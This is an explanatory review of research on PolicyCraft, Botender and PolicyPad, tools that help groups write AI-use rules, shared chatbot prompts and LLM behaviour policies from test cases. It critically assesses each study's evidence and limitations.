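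The formula gives the same score whichever side wins, so a vote of 1 to 18 would also score 0.30. A group that unanimously rejected every rule would have perfect consensus by this measure. The entropy figures therefore need to be read alongside the share of rules that won support. Both measures favour PolicyCraft in both classes.

The researchers also looked for reasons in a survey afterwards. PolicyCraft users agreed more strongly, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, that they could easily understand why people agreed or disagreed. This was the only one of the survey's five statements for which Kuo and colleagues report a difference.

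Whenever students created or edited a rule, they recorded what had prompted the change. Specific cases prompted a similar share of changes in both conditions, 58 per cent with PolicyCraft and 53 per cent with the baseline. But cases that somebody else had shared prompted 32 per cent of changes with PolicyCraft and only 19 per cent with the baseline, so PolicyCraft seems to have helped students use one another's cases.

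### Other explanations

The main weakness is that each class had only one group per condition, so the study compares two groups with two others. Kuo and colleagues report that the difference in entropy is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but their analysis treats the 80 rules as separate pieces of evidence. The same people wrote and voted on all of a group's rules, so one persuasive or quarrelsome student could have affected every result in that group. If PolicyCraft made no difference, the results in both classes would still favour it about one time in four by chance. The large gaps in support are some evidence that it helped, but the effect could easily be smaller in a study with many more groups.

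In Class 2, the PolicyCraft group produced eight well-supported rules and the baseline group seven, so nearly all the difference in percentages comes from the baseline group proposing more rules that were not well supported. The study's requirements may have contributed to this. PolicyCraft users could meet their quota of seven actions by adding cases or giving reasons, while baseline users could only work on rules or join discussions, so some of them may have proposed rules just to finish their homework. This explanation works less well for Class 1, where the PolicyCraft group had twice as many well-supported rules.

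Another difference was that only the PolicyCraft groups saw the seed cases. In Class 2, the PolicyCraft group kept the original coding rule and added that students should show they understand any code the AI produces. In Class 1, the PolicyCraft group wrote that AI must not create the solution for students. Priya would break both rules, but she could have followed the Class 2 baseline group's rule, which only asked for comments above and below AI-written code. This is good evidence that a well-chosen case can change a rule. But the instructors invented Priya, so it's hard to know how much of the change came from the students' own deliberation.

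The AI assistants probably had very little effect, since the 32 students who had them used them only 26 times in total. Some students found the assistants' suggestions repetitive and preferred real cases.

Kuo and colleagues consider whether students supported the rules simply because they had helped write them. They argue that participation alone cannot explain the difference in support, because baseline students had helped write their rules too. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, because PolicyCraft users had more ways to participate and, before the final vote, had seen how their classmates judged many cases. Some may have learned what the majority wanted and gone along with it.

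### Rules that were too detailed

People may support a rule they wrote even if it isn't a good one, so the researchers asked university students from outside the study to compare the groups' rules without knowing which system each group had used. The students' ratings did not differ significantly between PolicyCraft and the baseline.

The raters' comments explain why they might have been divided. One liked that the PolicyCraft rules directly answered whether a particular use was allowed, and thought the baseline rules read more like a list of sentiments about AI. Others found the PolicyCraft rules so thorough that students and instructors might lose track of them. The Class 1 coding rule, for instance, allows AI to write a very broad outline of a program but not a step-by-step one.

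Two of the paper's co-authors taught the classes, and they reviewed the rules before seeing the study's results. The Class 1 instructor thought the PolicyCraft rules were much better than the baseline ones. The Class 2 instructor found them more nuanced but also repetitive, and could not say which set was better overall. Because both instructors had a stake in the system, the second, less favourable opinion is more informative. Both wanted PolicyCraft to help students combine and generalise their rules, which it does not do. Its alerts encourage people to add an exception whenever a case goes wrong, but it has no similar prompt to simplify the rules.

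Kuo and colleagues accept this criticism and suggest publishing shorter rules with a few of the students' cases as examples, much as courts use both statutes and past decisions. They also argue that quality depends partly on the reader, and that support from the people a rule affects is valuable in itself. But each group voted only on its own rules, while the official policy would apply to the whole class. Asking each group to vote on the other's rules would have tested that support more fairly.

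### Who has the final say

After the vote, the instructors merged and edited the best-supported rules, asked the students for comments and adopted the result as official course policy. Unlike participants in many experiments, the students had real influence on rules they would have to follow, though the instructors made the final decisions.

The Class 1 PolicyCraft group even wrote a rule for the instructors, restricting their use of AI to grade work and give feedback. Kuo and colleagues do not report whether the rule remained after the editing. They say that PolicyCraft cannot overcome differences in power on its own. Wikipedia editors may be able to put their own rules into effect, but members of a more hierarchical organisation may still need their leaders' approval. PolicyCraft can give those members at most a proposal with evidence of support.

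Power also matters among the members. One rule in Class 2 limited the use of AI translation in written assignments. Students writing in a second language have much more at stake in such a rule than their classmates. PolicyCraft's alerts count every vote equally, so a small group with a lot to lose can only try to persuade the rest. Wikibench, by contrast, did not settle its labels by majority vote. Priya's case suggests that the person who chooses the seed cases also has influence.

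Organisers have a similar role in Polis, a better-known tool for public consultation. Participants in Polis write short statements about a topic and vote on whether they agree with other people's. The software then maps groups with similar opinions and shows where there is consensus (*AI-Voyager*, 2026). Its best-known use was by vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, on how to regulate Uber. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examines how the developer, the convener and the participants each shaped 119 Polis conversations. Researchers could usefully ask the same question about PolicyCraft.

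PolicyCraft borrows its display of votes from Polis, which gives policymakers a picture of public opinion that they still have to turn into a rule. In PolicyCraft, participants write the rule themselves and can check it against cases they have already judged. This gives them more control over the wording, but it takes more work and may not suit a large public. The largest PolicyCraft group in the study had 20 people, and students already found it difficult to keep track of the growing number of rules and cases.

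PolicyCraft's code is public, and Kuo and colleagues suggest that online forums or vTaiwan could use it, but published examples of its use beyond the two classes are hard to find. Other researchers have mostly cited it as an example. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study with emergency planners, mentions it as a way to structure deliberation. The clearest successor is Kuo's Botender, which uses cases to revise a chatbot's instructions. Botender generates these cases with software, while PolicyCraft's members mostly wrote theirs by hand.

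## How Botender and PolicyPad let groups write instructions for language models

In both rules for people and prompts for language models, a few general sentences have to cover situations the writer never thought of. But prompts are much easier to test. A class that restricts AI-written code may wait months for a difficult case, while a group that edits a chatbot's prompt can send the chatbot a message and read the reply in seconds. Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* that this makes language models well suited to prototyping, in which designers build a rough version early, try it out and change it.

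Two papers at CHI 2026 presented tools for writing language model instructions in groups. Kuo's Botender lets members of an online community write the instructions for a bot they share. PolicyPad, which Feng led, is mainly for professionals who write rules for how a model should behave in their field.

### A bot that members design together

Botender works on Discord, a chat service where each community has its own server with separate channels. Communities often use bots that outsiders built. These bots have few settings, and usually only a few members can program a replacement.

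Each task a Botender bot performs has two short prompts, a trigger that describes when the bot should act and an action that describes what it should do. One group in the field study wrote the trigger "Detect angry or aggressive language", with an action that made the bot talk like an old cowboy calming his horse. When somebody posts a message, a language model compares it with all the triggers and picks the most relevant task, or none. The model then uses that task's action to write a reply.

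To change the bot, a member opens a proposal on Botender's website, usually with a first draft of the new task. The proposal page shows several test cases, each with a message in a named channel and the reply the bot would give. Members give each reply a thumbs up or down and can discuss the proposal in a linked thread on Discord.

Anyone with access can edit the draft. Before saving an edit, they must test it and vote on at least one case. Botender also reruns the saved cases, so members can see whether a fix for one problem has brought back another. By default, a proposal needs three votes before anyone can put it into effect. Members must judge at least one saved case before voting on the proposal.

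### How Botender finds awkward cases

People with little experience writing prompts often test only the situation they have in mind. Botender therefore generates case-based provocations, which are scenarios meant to expose a flaw in the bot's instructions or a disagreement about them. Three pipelines look for ambiguous wording, overly narrow wording and unintended effects on the community. Each has a detector, a generator and an evaluator, which are separate prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model.

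Kuo and colleagues give "inappropriate language" as an example of an ambiguous phrase. Suppose a server wants its bot to post a reminder to be respectful whenever someone uses inappropriate language. The detector picks out the phrase and explains that it could mean swearing, insults or sexual remarks. The generator then writes messages that fit some of these meanings but not others. An invented example from a gaming channel is "that damn boss killed me again", which contains a swear word but insults nobody.

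Botender runs the bot on this message to get its actual reply. The evaluator checks the message and reply together, and keeps the case only if a person could see the problem without an explanation. It should reject a message full of slurs, because nearly everyone would expect a reminder. It should keep the case if the bot scolds the frustrated player. One member may approve of that reply and another may find it ridiculous, although both had been happy with the instruction's wording. They might then limit the trigger to insults aimed at other members.

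If the group used a list of banned words instead, the second pipeline would probably find a problem. Its detector infers the task's broader purpose and describes situations that the wording misses. For example, "Nobody would notice if you left", another invented message, is cruel but might not contain a banned word. The third pipeline looks for harm to the community, such as discouraging contributions or putting off newcomers. It might produce a case in which a new member swears once in a cheerful first post and is publicly scolded.

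A selector then picks five of the cases that passed, preferring ones that would make people reconsider the prompt and avoiding near-duplicates. Because GPT-4.1 runs the bot, looks for flaws and judges the results, a problem it doesn't detect could get through every stage. The generators also use a short description of the community. Groups could customise it, but none did, so the software wrote cases for a generic, friendly Discord server.

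### Are provocations better than ordinary test cases?

Kuo and colleagues tested the provocations in an online survey of 90 people with experience of online groups. They prepared nine prompts, and ten people reviewed each one. Every participant saw five provocations and five standard cases, which a language model had written without being told to challenge the prompt. Participants did not know which cases were the provocations.

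On average, the provocations scored 4.1 for revealing ways to improve the instructions, compared with 3.5 for the standard cases. They also scored higher, 3.9 to 3.2, on whether people might disagree about the bot's reply. The differences for individual cases were small, but most participants chose the provocations when asked which set revealed more problems.

The test favoured Botender. The researchers chose three prompts for each weakness that the pipelines look for, so the advantage could be smaller with prompts that people write for themselves. The standard cases also had no evaluator or selector to remove dull ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from looking for three particular weaknesses and how much from filtering. Participants rated the cases but did not rewrite the prompts, so the survey does not show that provocations lead to better bots.

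### Five days on six Discord servers

The field study involved 31 people in six existing communities. Each person received $100 and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, and each group had to put at least three tasks into effect.

| Server | Members | Participants | Deployed tasks | Saved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 5 | 5 | 18 | 166 |
| Fans of an indie band | 17 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
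| Research lab | 27 | 6 | 10 | 204 |
| Gaming group from a larger community | 50 | 6 | 17 | 183 |
| Friends who play games | 66 | 5 | 16 | 165 |
| Student hackathon organisers | 429 | 6 | 4 | 68 |
| Total | | 31 | 69 | 800 |

The groups used the bot in very different ways. The band's fans had it direct people to merchandise, the lab had it explain how to get access to a room, and one group of friends had it post a suspicious-looking GIF whenever somebody said something questionable. The total of 69 tasks includes the greeting that comes with Botender, which five groups kept. Not counting the greeting, the band's fans and the hackathon organisers deployed only the three tasks the study required.

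Botender generated 95 per cent of the 800 saved cases, which Kuo and colleagues take as evidence that the provocations were useful. But members had to vote on a test case before saving an edit, and voting on a generated case saved it automatically. They had to enter any other case by hand, so the figure partly reflects which option was easiest.

Participants said that 59 per cent of their edits addressed specific cases and 37 per cent addressed general issues. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much Botender contributed. In the PolicyCraft experiment, cases prompted about half of the changes even without any case features.

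Participants' comments about particular decisions are better evidence. One group was unsure about a task that mentioned religion, but agreed to it after the test cases showed that the bot handled the subject appropriately. On average, participants rated the cases 6.3 out of 7 for helping them find improvements and 5.5 for helping reveal possible disagreements. The band's fans reported little disagreement, perhaps because only three of them took part.

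Seeing a problem does not always stop a group from deploying a task. Members of the five-person server hesitated over a "gaslighting" task when they saw that its replies dismissed people's feelings. Kuo and colleagues cite this as an example of cases discouraging deployment, but their list of deployed tasks includes one called "gaslight", which tells the bot to call users' concerns irrational. The friends may have decided that the joke was worth it.

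The list also shows problems that the provocations missed or could not fix. The gaming group deployed a task to summarise the previous day's messages each morning. The task could not work as written because Botender receives only one message and its channel name, and sends a single reply. Two of the three evaluators have instructions to reject cases that require abilities the bot lacks, so they were unlikely to expose this kind of mistake.

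The same group had one task that answered positive messages with an uplifting proverb and another that answered "overly positive" ones with hostile gloom. A cheerful message could trigger either. Botender does not check for conflicts between tasks, a feature one participant requested. No group had more than six participants, and Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the process might become difficult with many more people making proposals.

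### Mental health experts at OpenAI's workshops

Botender's prompts affect one bot on one server, while an LLM policy can affect millions of people if a company uses it to train a model. An LLM policy is a written set of rules and guidelines for how a language model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 online workshops that OpenAI and a small group of outside researchers held between January and April 2024 on how models should answer questions about mental health. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the participants, nine US clinical mental health experts, all but one of whom had a doctorate. The experts mostly sorted example questions into categories in the earlier weeks and drafted and voted on rules in the later ones.

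The experts could not try out a model that followed their rules. One pointed out that a rule that sounds good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". They also spent a lot of time on wording, which they thought was a poor use of their expertise. Discussion went better when they had a realistic conversation to look at. One expert, for instance, said the model should ask how long a person had been having dark thoughts and what support that person had.

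The researchers showed the experts three prototypes of a tool to address these problems, revising it after each session. The result was PolicyPad.

### Writing and testing in the same place

PolicyPad looks like a shared online document, with a private sidebar where each person can test a model that follows the group's draft. The model is Meta's Llama 3.3, which the researchers chose partly because it had only basic guardrails. The sidebar contains sample conversations, where an expert can ask the model to answer again under the latest draft or continue the conversation to see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Testing in private lets people follow their own concerns without the group influencing them.

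Anyone can bring a conversation into the shared document, where the group can rewrite the model's reply. Another model then suggests a rule that would produce replies more like the rewritten one. This lets experts show what they want without wording the rule themselves. PolicyPad also checks the draft policy against the group's own standards, such as whether it explains technical terms.

Feng and Kuo's team tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, in eight groups of two to four. Each group spent 25 minutes writing with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler version, which had the shared document and the model but not the built-in conversations, suggested rules or checks. The groups wrote about the model's tone with one version and about firm limits on its behaviour with the other, and the researchers varied the order.

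### How the researchers measured novelty

The researchers compared every rule with a collection of existing ones from the Model Spec, Claude's constitution and earlier workshops with legal experts. GPT-4.1 first judged each rule three times, using different definitions of novelty. If it judged the rule new all three times, it looked for the most relevant existing passages, and Feng checked these against the full documents. Two members of the research team then made the final decision.

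By this measure, the groups wrote 40 new rules with PolicyPad (51.9 per cent of the total) and ten with the simpler version (18.2 per cent). The percentages imply totals of about 77 and 55 rules, so the groups also wrote more rules overall with PolicyPad.

Many of the new rules added professional detail. One legal group wanted the model to answer questions about what a person can do, but to refer them to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. Another wanted it to ask where the user lives before giving a full answer, because laws vary by location. A mental health group wrote that when someone is very distressed, the model should give crisis contacts with little other text.

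The size of the gap is less certain than it appears. Before discussing their differences, the two human judges agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). PolicyPad's model also suggested rules, a feature the simpler version lacked. Participants accepted every suggestion, so some of the new rules probably came partly from AI. Five of the ten mental health experts had also attended the OpenAI workshops and may have arrived with ideas from them.

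When experts rated the policies of another group in their field, their ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions, either in how far they agreed with a policy or in whether they thought it covered important issues. PolicyPad seems to have helped experts add things that existing policies left out, but there is no evidence yet that a model following their rules would serve people better.

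### Community members or credentialed experts

In Botender, people can help write the instructions because they belong to the community, while PolicyPad's studies recruited people for their professional knowledge. Feng and colleagues required participants to have at least two years of experience working with clients and an advanced degree, finished or in progress. They acknowledge that this defines expertise narrowly.

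In one task from the five-person server, the bot was supposed to answer posts about mental health with "It is what it is" half the time, and otherwise give the best answer it could. Experts using PolicyPad could miss the humour in this, since the friends know one another's sense of humour better than any psychologist would. But Botender has no reliable way to bring in expert knowledge, such as the view of experts in the PolicyPad study that models should assess risk before engaging deeply with a user.

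Experts have blind spots and interests too. The studies did not recruit people as patients or legal clients, who might know why someone turns to a chatbot instead of a professional. Many of the new rules told the model to send users to a human expert. This may well be safer, but it also protects the experts' work, and Feng and colleagues suggest that professionals could use such rules to stop AI from imitating them. Mental health experts also disagreed about whether a model could act like a therapist while a person waited for professional help.

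Both systems can be opened to people beyond their first users. Feng and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that anyone with relevant personal experience could count as an expert, such as teachers adapting a model for their schools. Botender can leave out most of a community, because only administrators have access at first, though they can let others in. On the hackathon server, six people designed a bot for 429 members, and three votes were enough to change it. Thirty of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender; the exception was an administrator who wanted to remove tasks without needing anyone else's vote.

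The larger difference is that a Botender group can put its instructions into effect immediately, though only within limits set by the company behind the model. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), developers and users can change defaults such as tone but cannot override the company's hard rules.

PolicyPad's groups wrote the kind of policy that could shape those limits, but could not enact it. OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to the Model Spec and considers public feedback, but its staff approve the final version. Feng and colleagues describe the experts' policies as rough prototypes and leave finishing them to future work. They do not report that OpenAI or any other developer has adopted a rule from the workshops or the evaluation.
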